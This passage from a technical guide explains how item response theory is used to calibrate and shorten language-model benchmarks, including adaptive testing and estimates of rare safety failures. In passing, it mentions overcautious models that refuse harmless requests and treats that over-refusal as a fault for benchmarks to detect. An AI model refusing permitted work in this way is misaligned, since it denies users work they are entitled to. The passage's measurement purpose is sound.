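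### Faulty items and negative discrimination

Faulty items are especially harmful near the top of a scale, where models make few genuine mistakes. Truong and colleagues cite earlier work that found about 5% of GSM8K questions to be invalid. In that work, correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score to the second-highest among the models compared.

A negative discrimination estimate can reveal a faulty item. Suppose a question has four options, the correct answer is A, and the answer key says B. Strong models choose A and are marked wrong, while weak models guess and are marked correct about a quarter of the time. The pass rate falls as ability rises, so the fitted discrimination parameter, a, is negative.

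Truong and colleagues turn this into a general check. If all the items measure one trait and every item curve rises with it, a model that passes one item should be more likely to pass any other. Local independence rules out other sources of correlation, so no pair of items should correlate negatively across the pool. The researchers start from the Rasch model, but this step also works for a two-parameter model with all discriminations positive. They flag items that correlate poorly with the other items or with the total score for expert review.

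They tried this on nine benchmarks, flagging 50 items in each. On the best of the nine, experts confirmed faults in 84% of the flagged items. But even a random selection would have found quite a few, since a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions found faults in about 30%, mostly in the automatic grading. For example, on a question asking for a total price, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

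A model can score lower on a safety benchmark because it understands the prompt better. One AIR-Bench item tests whether models produce negative stereotypes. The prompt is a request, in heavy slang, for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher.

Negative correlations can also come from good items that measure different traits. Overcautious models correctly refuse harmful requests but also refuse harmless ones that look harmful, so in a pool made up mostly of harmful requests, the harmless ones could have negative discrimination. Deleting every item with negative discrimination would then remove the only check on excessive refusal. Evaluators should calibrate the two kinds of request separately and read an item before deleting it.

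Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated five capability benchmarks for an adaptive test called ATLAS and report negative discrimination in 3.2–5.7% of items. One item from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, had an accuracy of 0.89 and a discrimination of −0.43. The researchers attribute this to linguistic cues that models could exploit. Before fitting, they removed items that correlated weakly with the total score, so the original benchmarks may contain more items with negative discrimination. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to all the original items or only to those that remained.

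In the two-parameter model, the ability estimate weights each pass by a, so passing an item with a negative a lowers the estimate, even if the item has little information. Li and colleagues suggest that IRT limits the damage automatically, because an item's information depends on a², which is only 0.18 here. But squaring hides the sign, so an item with a = −2 has as much information as one with a = 2, and a program that picks the most informative items could easily select it. Li and colleagues avoid this by excluding items with a negative a during calibration. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* instead forces every discrimination to be positive, so a mislabelled item would probably get a value near zero and go unnoticed. Checking the correlations before fitting is safer.

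Correlations can't find every faulty item. If the answer key to a very hard problem is wrong, perhaps no model will match it, and an item that every model fails has no correlation with anything. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Items that all the strongest models fail therefore deserve a manual check, especially if the models give the same "wrong" answer.

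Coding benchmarks have a similar problem when their tests reject correct solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that OpenAI gave this as one reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In its own audit of coding tasks, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag tasks based on the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests. AI agents and experienced engineers then investigated the flagged tasks. This method can find faults even in tasks that every model fails.

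### Easy items worth keeping

Li and colleagues discard any item with a mean accuracy above 95%. That is reasonable for a test meant to rank models, but an evaluator may want to keep easy items that work properly to check whether a new version of a model has become worse, or to measure how often a model fails at something it should nearly always do.

Suppose a model at θ = 1 takes 100 items with a = 1 and b = −3. It should fail about two of them. If a fine-tuned version fails ten, something has almost certainly changed, since an unchanged model would fail that many less than once in 10,000 tries. Similarly, a researcher who adjusts a circuit until it handles unusual sentences about necklaces should still check that it handles the ordinary ones.

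Easy items can also put an upper bound on the rate of rare failures. If a model fails a proportion p of requests, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A perfect result on 100 prompts, the size of SimpleSafetyTests, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The bound falls to 0.3% with 1,000 prompts and 0.03% with 10,000. One failure in 1,000 raises the bound to about 0.47%.

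The bound assumes independent trials, and variations on one template are not independent. It also applies only to requests like those in the sample, so a random sample of ordinary requests is weak evidence about users who keep rewording a prompt until it works. If the judge misses some unsafe responses, the true bound is higher.

Items chosen for their information don't give this bound, because they are not a random sample of requests. A benchmark used for both purposes needs an informative set of items for comparing models and a separate random sample, including easy items, for estimating how often the models fail.

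## Estimating item parameters from a small set of models

To choose items by difficulty and discrimination, an evaluator first has to estimate both from a set of respondents' answers, a step called calibration. A human exam may have thousands of respondents. The largest psychometric study of safety benchmarks so far, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, had only 192 language models, and many AI studies have far fewer.

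### Calibration step by step

An evaluator starts by collecting a response matrix and checking it for errors. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) uses the public results of SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 items are real software issues to fix. The 168 respondents are coding agents, each a language model combined with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. Bulut compared the agents' item-by-item results with their reported scores and found two broken files. One file marked every item as a failure, although the agent's reported score was 69.6%.

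The next step is to drop items on which all agents got the same result, such as the 27 issues that none of the remaining 166 agents resolved. If every agent fails an item, a higher difficulty always fits the data better, so the difficulty estimate has no upper limit. These items are worth keeping on file because a future agent may resolve some of them.

The evaluator then fits the model and checks it against held-out responses. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu et al.) fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. It measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC was 0.85 on the training responses and 0.83 on the held-out ones, so there was little overfitting. However, a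 good AUC mainly requires separating strong language models from weak ones and easy questions from hard ones, so the estimates for many individual items can still be poor.

Refitting on different respondents tests the item parameters more directly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 language models, then removed each model in turn and refitted. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. This is weak evidence that the estimates are stable, because each refit shares 11 models with the original fit. If every response were a coin flip, an item's pass rate among 12 models would still have a correlation of √(11/12), or about 0.96, with its pass rate among 11 of them. Comparing estimates from two halves that share no models is much more informative.

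### Estimation methods

The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together make the observed responses most likely. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a 57-subject multiple-choice benchmark, rejects this method because each new respondent adds another unknown ability, so the item estimates do not converge to the true values however many respondents there are. In the Rasch model with two items, the estimated difficulty gap converges to twice the true gap. The bias shrinks to roughly one part in n with n items, so in the Rasch model it matters for a short questionnaire but hardly at all for MMLU's 14,042 questions.

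Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by leaving individual abilities until later. It assumes that abilities follow some distribution φ, usually a standard normal, and averages over it:

likelihood = product over respondents of ∫ P(responses | θ) φ(θ) dθ.

The usual algorithm repeats two steps. It first spreads each respondent over a grid of possible abilities, giving more weight to abilities that better fit the respondent's answers. It then refits every item curve to the weighted counts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mirt, a popular software package for this method, can fail when an item has nearly constant responses or when two items have nearly identical response patterns. Both are hard to avoid with few models and thousands of items.

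Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a prior for every parameter and draws many complete sets of abilities and item parameters, with more plausible sets appearing more often. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each parameter is. Evaluators check that sampling has run long enough by starting several chains from different points and confirming that they reach the same region. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that the computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, which can make the method impractical with millions of responses.

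Variational inference replaces the sampling with optimisation. It searches a simple family of distributions, such as a separate normal distribution for each parameter, for the member closest to the distribution that full sampling would produce. The MMLU audit used it on about 14 million responses. The simple family usually ignores correlations between parameters, so it tends to understate the uncertainty. The quality of the estimates also depends on the software, and in the tests in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework*, the package py-irt gave substantially worse estimates than the alternatives.

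Neural estimators, such as Zhou and colleagues' PSN-IRT, train networks to output parameters that reproduce the response matrix. With the 12 language models in that study, an item can have only 2¹² = 4,096 different patterns of passes and failures. The study has 41,871 items, so even if every pattern occurred, about ten items would share each one on average, and the responses alone are no basis for giving those items different parameters.

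In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural estimator on simulated data, where the true parameters are known. They generated response matrices under three item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, with 18,000 conditions in all. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Many AI benchmarks are large, cover few models and have abilities that are not normally distributed.

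As Bulut reports, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 respondents are too few to recover item parameters well. They recommend simulating data from the fitted model and checking whether the estimation procedure recovers the parameters that generated the data. Bulut did this with simulated leaderboards of 15 language models and 6 scaffolds, in which either 30% or 60% of the 90 possible combinations took the test. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, even though some leaderboards had only 27 respondents. The two results are compatible because Bulut used an extended Rasch model, which has no discriminations to estimate. The simulated data also satisfied the model's assumptions, so estimates from real data are probably worse.

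### Few models, in clusters and families

The formula for the standard error of ability also works for difficulty if we sum the information over respondents instead of items. Suppose 30 respondents have normally distributed abilities and an item has a = 1. The standard error of its difficulty is about 0.40 if b = 0 and 0.75 if b = 3, because few respondents have abilities near 3. With 192 respondents, the figures are 0.16 and 0.30. These are best cases because they treat the abilities and the discrimination as known. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a conventional minimum of 200 respondents for a stable two-parameter fit.

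Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found in simulations that errors in the item parameter estimates fall in proportion to 1/√N with N models as respondents. Halving the errors therefore takes four times as many models. Adding more items improves the ability estimates but does little for the parameters of existing items. Asking the same model again reduces random noise but doesn't add a respondent.

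One way to learn more from each model is to record the probability it gives to the correct answer instead of a pass or a failure. Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 respondents scored pass or fail. Adding 50 respondents with recorded probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored pass or fail. This result depends on the assumption that the probabilities are less noisy.

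Real probabilities may also measure something different from right-or-wrong scores. A model that gives the correct option a 60% probability will answer correctly every time if it always picks the most likely option. On MMLU, the average probability of the correct answer was lower than accuracy for the 22 models with both kinds of data, so using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores changed their ability estimates. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models, and a free-text refusal has no fixed set of options to assign them to.

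Clustered abilities cause a different problem. Suppose half the models are at θ = −2 and pass an item 5% of the time, and the other half are at θ = 2 and pass it 95% of the time. The two-parameter model fits these rates exactly with a = 1.47 and b = 0, but it could fit any two rates, so the data don't test the shape of the curve. The difficulty estimate implies that a model at θ = 0 would pass half the time, but there are no respondents at that ability.

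Many models are also related, because developers release several sizes and versions of a model and other people fine-tune them. The MMLU audit began with 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of base family and size. Related models tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average probability for one MMLU subject, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band.

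The MMLU audit considers this redundancy harmless for item parameters, given a thousand models. That seems too optimistic, because if a question is unusually easy for one model family, each additional member repeats the same evidence. Takayama and Shimizu note that their standard errors assume independent respondents and that related models can violate this assumption.

### Items that split the models perfectly

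Suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and only the two stronger ones pass an item. If the item has difficulty 0 and discrimination a, the probability of these responses is σ(0.5a)² × σ(1.5a)². This is 0.26 for a = 1, 0.48 for a = 2, 0.85 for a = 5 and 0.9999 for a = 20. Raising a always makes these responses more likely, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. In practice, the software keeps raising a until it reaches its step limit. This happened to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues on most of their eight benchmarks when they fitted the two-parameter model without priors.

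Some items will split a small group of models perfectly by luck, especially when there are thousands of items. These items are most harmful when an evaluator selects by information, because they would be among the first selected. An item with a = 20 has a maximum information of 100, 400 times the maximum for an item with a = 1.

A prior on discrimination solves this by making extreme values implausible in advance. Suppose the prior on ln a is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. For the same four models, the most plausible value of ln a given their responses corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.26. With 100 models at each of the same four abilities, and an item that split them just as cleanly, the estimate would rise to about 9. With few models, the estimates therefore depend heavily on the evaluator's choice of prior.

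Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept, −ab. They tested the effect by splitting the language models into two halves at random and fitting each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The figures are averages over 10 random splits:

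| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the best items was noise. The improvement with priors is partly automatic, because a prior so strong that it gave every item the same discrimination would retain 100% of that discrimination without showing which items are better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, which suggests that they are much weaker than that. The stronger test is whether the selected items measure new models better than random items do.

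Splitting the models at random also makes the task easier, because closely related models can end up in both halves. Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models, so both halves almost certainly included Qwen models. Putting all of a developer's models in the same half would show whether the item parameters carry over to a model family that wasn't used to estimate them.

A prior on discrimination alone may not stop the other parameters from becoming extreme. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* fitted a two-parameter model to 15 language models, with a penalty that pulled discriminations towards 1. The largest discrimination was a reasonable 1.70, but abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the fit never converged. The probability of passing depends on the product a(θ − b), so if the penalty keeps a small, the optimiser can still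 reach the same near-certain predictions by moving θ and b apart. A prior on ability, such as the standard normal distribution used in marginal maximum likelihood, helps prevent this.

Small cohorts also limit how complex the item response model can be. AIC and BIC, two common criteria for comparing models, penalise extra parameters, but BIC does so more heavily at this sample size. The two-parameter model had a better AIC than the Rasch model on all eight safety benchmarks, but the Rasch model had the better BIC on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC results to its heavy penalty, and likelihood-ratio tests reject equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. Together with the split-half result, this suggests that items differ in discrimination, but that about 170 models are too few to estimate each item's discrimination well.

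Adding a guessing parameter improved AIC only on HarmBench, perhaps because its automated judge was lenient on some items. Adding a slip parameter never helped. On several benchmarks, the model with a slip parameter had a lower likelihood than the simpler model nested within it, which can only happen if the optimiser failed to find the best fit.

The choice of IRT model matters less for ranking respondents. Bulut fitted the Rasch and two-parameter models to the 473 SWE-bench tasks that some but not all agents resolved. The two-parameter model had better AIC and BIC values, but the two models' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995. An evaluator who only wants to rank a few AI models can therefore use the Rasch model.

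### Dependence between similar items

Even with perfect item parameters, adding up information over items overstates a test's precision if the items violate local independence. The size of the error depends on how strongly the items remain correlated after accounting for ability.

Let ρ be the average of these remaining correlations over all pairs of items. If all n items have equal information, positive correlations increase the variance of the ability estimate by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The test is then only as informative as

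effective count = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent items. As n grows, the effective count approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. If counterfactual pairs from one template have ρ = 0.1, then 100 pairs are worth 9.2 independent ones and 1,000 pairs are worth 9.9.

Small correlations matter on large benchmarks, and they are hard to estimate. Four attempts to estimate ρ for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, used the same data from about 70 language models and 1,000 items:

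| Method | ρ | Ceiling | Effective count of 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias correction based on the number of models | 0.0391 | about 26 | about 25 |
| Bias correction based on the number of items | 0.0019 | about 518 | about 340 |
| Same, with pairs of items weighted by information | 0.0013 | about 746 | about 430 |
| Fit to the growth of information across the dataset | 0.0008 | about 1,263 | about 560 |

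The ceiling of 26 comes from a mistake, because the correction should depend on the number of items. The other three ceilings still differ by a factor of 2.4. Even on the most favourable estimate, the true standard error of ability with all 1,000 items is about a third larger than the usual formula gives.

A small pilot study is inconclusive because its estimate is imprecise. Estimates from random sets of 200 Omni-MATH items averaged 0.0015, with a standard deviation of 0.0010. An average can also hide groups of near-duplicates, so it is better to look for highly correlated pairs of items and to count templates as well as items.

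The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much information related models provide. Suppose 1,000 models belong to 50 families of 20, and responses within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after the fit accounts for ability. Each family then provides about as much information as 1.9 independent models, and the whole set provides about as much as 95.

### Predicting the difficulty of new items

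Calibrating a new item normally requires running it on the whole set of models. Amortised calibration, introduced in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), instead predicts the item's difficulty from its text. The researchers convert each calibrated item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and train a model to predict difficulty from the embedding. They also train a generator that writes new items for a requested difficulty.

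The paper measures the generator's error as the gap between the requested difficulty and the difficulty the trained predictor assigns to the new question. If the predictor overestimates the difficulty of long questions, the generator could write long, easy questions and still appear accurate. An evaluator should therefore run a sample of generated questions on real models. The paper acknowledges that poor embeddings can lead to wrong difficulties, and that responses also depend on settings such as temperature and whether the model reasons step by step.

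Simple features of an item may be poor predictors of its difficulty. In Bulut's analysis, the software project a task came from explained only 7% of the variation in difficulty.

Demand scales instead rate each item by what it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for this, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model applied them to 16,108 items from 63 tasks. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Another scale covers volume, because ten easy sums in a single item are harder to get right than one, even though the mathematics is no more advanced.

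These levels stay the same when new models appear, whereas an IRT difficulty of 1.5 is relative to the models in the calibration group. The researchers estimated each language model's ability on the same scales from its results on the annotated items. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is below the demand. In tests with 15 language models, the demand levels predicted results more accurately than embeddings or fine-tuned models did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This favours rubrics over text embeddings for unfamiliar items, although the embedding baselines predicted passes and failures, not IRT difficulties.

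For safety evaluations, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 28 rubrics for propensities, or tendencies to behave in particular ways, along with banks of synthetic items. Its annotations use demand intervals, which suit traits such as caution because a model can be too cautious for one request and not cautious enough for another.

Demand scales are most attractive when there are very few models. But a rubric level does not show how sharply an item separates models, so an evaluator who wants to choose items by information still needs real responses to estimate discrimination.

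## Choosing items: fixed subsets and adaptive tests

Once an evaluator has estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can use the estimates to build either a fixed subset or an adaptive test. A fixed subset is a shorter version of the benchmark that every model takes. An adaptive test picks each item based on the model's answers so far, so weak and strong models get mostly different items.

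### Rules for fixed subsets

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* describes three selection rules. The simplest adds up the information each item gives about every calibration model and keeps the items with the highest totals.

This rule favours items suited to the ability of most of the calibration models. Suppose eight models are at θ = 0 and two are at θ = 3, and the pool has plenty of items with a = 2 at each of two difficulties, b = 0 and b = 3. An item at b = 0 gives one unit of information about each of the eight weaker models and almost none about the other two, for a total of 8.0. An item at b = 3 gives a total of only 2.1. A ten-item subset would therefore contain only items at b = 0. The standard error of ability would be 0.32 for the weaker models and 3.2 for the stronger two, which is too large to be useful.

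The second rule is greedy: at each step, it adds the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. In the example, it first picks an item at b = 0, then one at b = 3, because the two strong models still have very large standard errors. After ten items, it has seven at b = 0 and three at b = 3. The standard errors are 0.38 for the eight weaker models and 0.57 for the two stronger ones, so losing a little precision on the weaker models makes the stronger ones measurable.

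The greedy rule still chooses items based only on the calibration models. Without the two strong models, nothing would lead it to choose an item at b = 3, and the subset would measure the next strong model poorly. The third rule avoids this by sorting the pool into four equal groups by difficulty and taking items from each group in turn, again using the summed standard errors to choose among them. Some of these items will add little information about current models, but they make it possible to measure later ones. The pool must also contain hard items, since the hardest quarter of an easy benchmark may still be easy.

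On most of the safety benchmarks in that paper, the total-information rule reproduced the full ranking less well than the other two.

### tinyBenchmarks and metabench

Researchers first used IRT to shorten language model benchmarks with fixed subsets. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated a model's score on MMLU from only 100 of its roughly 14,000 items. The average error was under 2%, according to *tinyBenchmarks*. One version of the method groups items with similar fitted parameters and runs one representative from each group. It estimates the model's ability from these responses, then uses the item curves to predict the results on the items it skipped:

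estimated score = (passes on the items run + sum of P(θ) over the items skipped) / number of items in the benchmark.

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) doubt that these item curves were well estimated, because the calibration used only 395 models and assumed up to 15 separate abilities. They used over 5,000 models and one ability per benchmark to reduce six capability benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858. They divided the range of abilities into quantiles and chose the most informative item in each, so that the items cover the abilities of the calibration models evenly. A regression then estimates the full score from the results. When it used the results from all six short tests, the root mean square error was 1.24 percentage points for a single benchmark and 0.58 points for the average of all six.

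To test whether careful selection helped, Kipnis and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets of the same size from each benchmark and fitted a regression to each. When predictions used only a benchmark's own items, the metabench subset had a lower error than all 10,000 random subsets on five of the six benchmarks. On MMLU, its error was 1.74 points, compared with 1.91 for the best random subset. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have identified the best random subset in advance. Random subsets of up to 200 items still had a median error below 3 points on every benchmark.

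### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test repeats a short procedure:

1. Start with an ability estimate, usually 0, the average of the calibration group.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current estimate, and choose the most informative one.
3. Run the model on that item and score the response.
4. Re-estimate the model's ability from all its responses so far.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

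This invented example uses a pool of six items. Four have a = 2, with b = −1, 0, 1 and 1.5. The fifth has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and the sixth has a = 1 and b = 1. The prior for ability is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prior contributes one unit of information, so the standard error is 1 / √(1 + sum of I(θ)) and starts at 1.

| Step | Estimate before | Item chosen | Its information | Response | Estimate after | Standard error after |
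|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a = 2, b = 0 | 1.00 | pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.52 | a = 2, b = 1 | 0.80 | pass | 1.10 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.10 | a = 2, b = 1.5 | 0.86 | fail | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.91 | a = 1.5, b = 0.5 | 0.51 | pass | 1.05 | 0.52 |

The loop chooses a harder item after each of the two passes and an easier one after the failure. At step 4, the remaining item with a = 2 has a difficulty of −1. The model would almost certainly pass it, so it gives only 0.08 units of information. The loop instead chooses an item with lower discrimination whose difficulty is closer to the model's ability.

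The standard error falls more slowly as the test goes on. Reducing it from 0.52 to 0.3 would take about eight more well-matched items with a = 2, and reducing it to 0.1 would take almost a hundred.

An adaptive test gives a model items it has a roughly even chance of passing, so a very strong model and a very weak one could both pass about half. The raw pass rate is therefore meaningless as a score, and evaluators have to report θ or convert it into an estimated score on the full benchmark. Adaptive tests are also harder to run in bulk, because each item depends on the previous response, whereas a model can take all the items of a fixed subset at once.

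### Continuous scores

Many tasks have no natural pass or fail result. A summary might get a score for its overlap with a reference text, and a judge might rate an answer from 1 to 5. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) adapts the adaptive testing loop to any score that can be rescaled to between 0 and 1.

The method keeps the logistic curve but uses it for the expected score, μ = σ(θ − b). Actual scores are normally distributed around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ). If k = 1, the variance is the same as for pass-or-fail scores, and a smaller k means less noise. The information from one response is approximately μ(1 − μ)/k, so k corresponds to 1/a² in the two-parameter model. With k = 0.1, a response with an expected score of 0.5 gives 2.5 units of information, ten times as much as a pass-or-fail item with a = 1. The method estimates only one k for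 each combination of dataset and scoring method, so it can't favour items with higher discrimination.

Balkır and colleagues also use fewer items by stopping as soon as the ranking is clear. Suppose two models have ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.8, each with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, so the first model has about a 92% chance of being better. The method requires 97.5% by default, so both standard errors would have to fall to about 0.14, which takes nearly twice as much information. If the second model's estimate were 0, the first model would almost certainly be better and testing could stop. When the order of a pair is still uncertain, the method gives the next item to the model where it would reduce uncertainty more relative to its cost.

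They tested this with 21 models on five tasks, including summarisation and translation, by repeatedly holding out four models and ranking them. With 2% of the full testing budget, the adaptive method's rank agreement with the full evaluation (Kendall's τ) was 0.75, compared with about 0.62 for random sampling with the same budget. This means the adaptive method put about 88% of model pairs in the same order as the full evaluation, and random sampling about 81%.

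The 2% excludes calibration, which required running the other 17 models on every item at four temperature settings, or 68 full evaluations. Each later evaluation saves about 98% of a full one, so the savings exceed the calibration work after roughly 70 evaluations. A laboratory that tests every training checkpoint will reach that number quickly, but an evaluator with ten models to compare is better off running the full benchmark, unless someone else has already calibrated it.

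### Trials on capability benchmarks

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to follow models through pretraining in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, gives every checkpoint the same number of items. They compared it with two baselines that use randomly chosen items, one scored by accuracy and the other by IRT ability estimates. These comparisons separate the effect of IRT scoring from that of adaptive selection.

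In the table below, rank distance is the average gap between a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests the same capability. Fluctuation is the total movement of the training curve, up and down, divided by its net change, so a curve that only rises scores about 1. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Items | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Ability, adaptive items |
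|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, even when items are chosen at random. Adaptive selection matters more for fluctuation, which it cuts by about two thirds with 100 items. With 500 items, the three methods hardly differ in rank distance, but the adaptive curve is still much smoother. Smoothness matters most to a researcher checking whether the last thousand training steps helped.

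In tests of 100 MMLU items, Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled items than random selection did, an average of 0.01 compared with 0.75, because mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination. When Hofmann and colleagues used the standard error to decide when to stop, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag items early in training and over 80 midway through, so any fixed length would have been too long for some checkpoints or too short for others.

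Li and colleagues tested finished models with ATLAS. They calibrated each of five benchmarks on between 3,467 and 4,680 models from a public leaderboard and held back a tenth of the models for testing. ATLAS uses at least 30 items and at most 500, and otherwise stops when the standard error reaches a chosen threshold. The paper describes the saving as up to 90% of the items, although on HellaSwag it is over 99%, with an average of 41 items from a bank of 5,600. These are the results with the strictest threshold, a standard error of 0.1:

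| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Error in ability, ATLAS | Error in ability, 100 random items | Error in accuracy, ATLAS | Error in accuracy, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

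ATLAS estimated ability at least as well as 100 random items on every benchmark, and much better on three. For estimating accuracy, the random items did about as well as ATLAS on four benchmarks and clearly better on GSM8K. ATLAS used fewer items, but on GSM8K about 45 random items would match the 70 it chose, if the error of random sampling is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

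Li and colleagues summarise such comparisons with an efficiency score, which multiplies a method's relative error by its relative number of items. The score favours short tests too strongly. Using a quarter as many random items roughly doubles the error, so by this measure 25 random items are twice as efficient as 100.

The HellaSwag result also suggests that the reported standard errors are too small. If the standard error were 0.1, the average absolute error should be about 0.08, but it was 0.157. Noisy item parameters are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the calibration used thousands of models. Other possible explanations are dependence between items and a second trait that the item response model leaves out. Evaluators should therefore check the standard error against full results for a few models before using it to decide when to stop testing.

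### Agreement with the full benchmark

An error of 0.157 means that ATLAS came close to the ability estimate from the full item bank, but not that HellaSwag measures common sense. If the full benchmark partly measures memorisation, a subset that reproduces its results will too. Almost all the evidence for shortened benchmarks, including the results for tinyBenchmarks and metabench, shows only how closely they reproduce the full benchmark's results.

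Hofmann and colleagues' rank distance is somewhat stronger evidence because it involves a second benchmark. However, HellaSwag and WinoGrande are both public multiple-choice tests, and a shared flaw would make each a better predictor of the other. Testing validity requires an outcome that doesn't come from a similar test, such as how often users have to correct a model's work. No selection rule can provide that outcome, but a shorter test leaves more money for collecting it.

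### Random samples and stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from 50 items. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In the first experiment, they split the models at random into a group for calibration and a group for testing. In the second, they calibrated on the weakest 50% and tested on the strongest 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a new model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods:

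| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| IRT method from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Average of 50 random items with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For models similar to those used for fitting, a regression on randomly chosen items beat the IRT method. This suggests that modelling the relationship between the subset and the full score matters more than the choice of items. For stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average, because it was fitted to weaker models and kept predicting scores near their range. The IRT method lost much less accuracy, but it no longer beat the plain average.

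The corrected average was the only one of the 11 methods that beat the plain average in both experiments. It predicts the new model's result on each unused item from the older models' results on that item. It then corrects these predictions by their average error on the 50 items the new model took. If the older models' results predict the new model's poorly, the correction removes most of the resulting error, and the estimate is about as good as the plain average.

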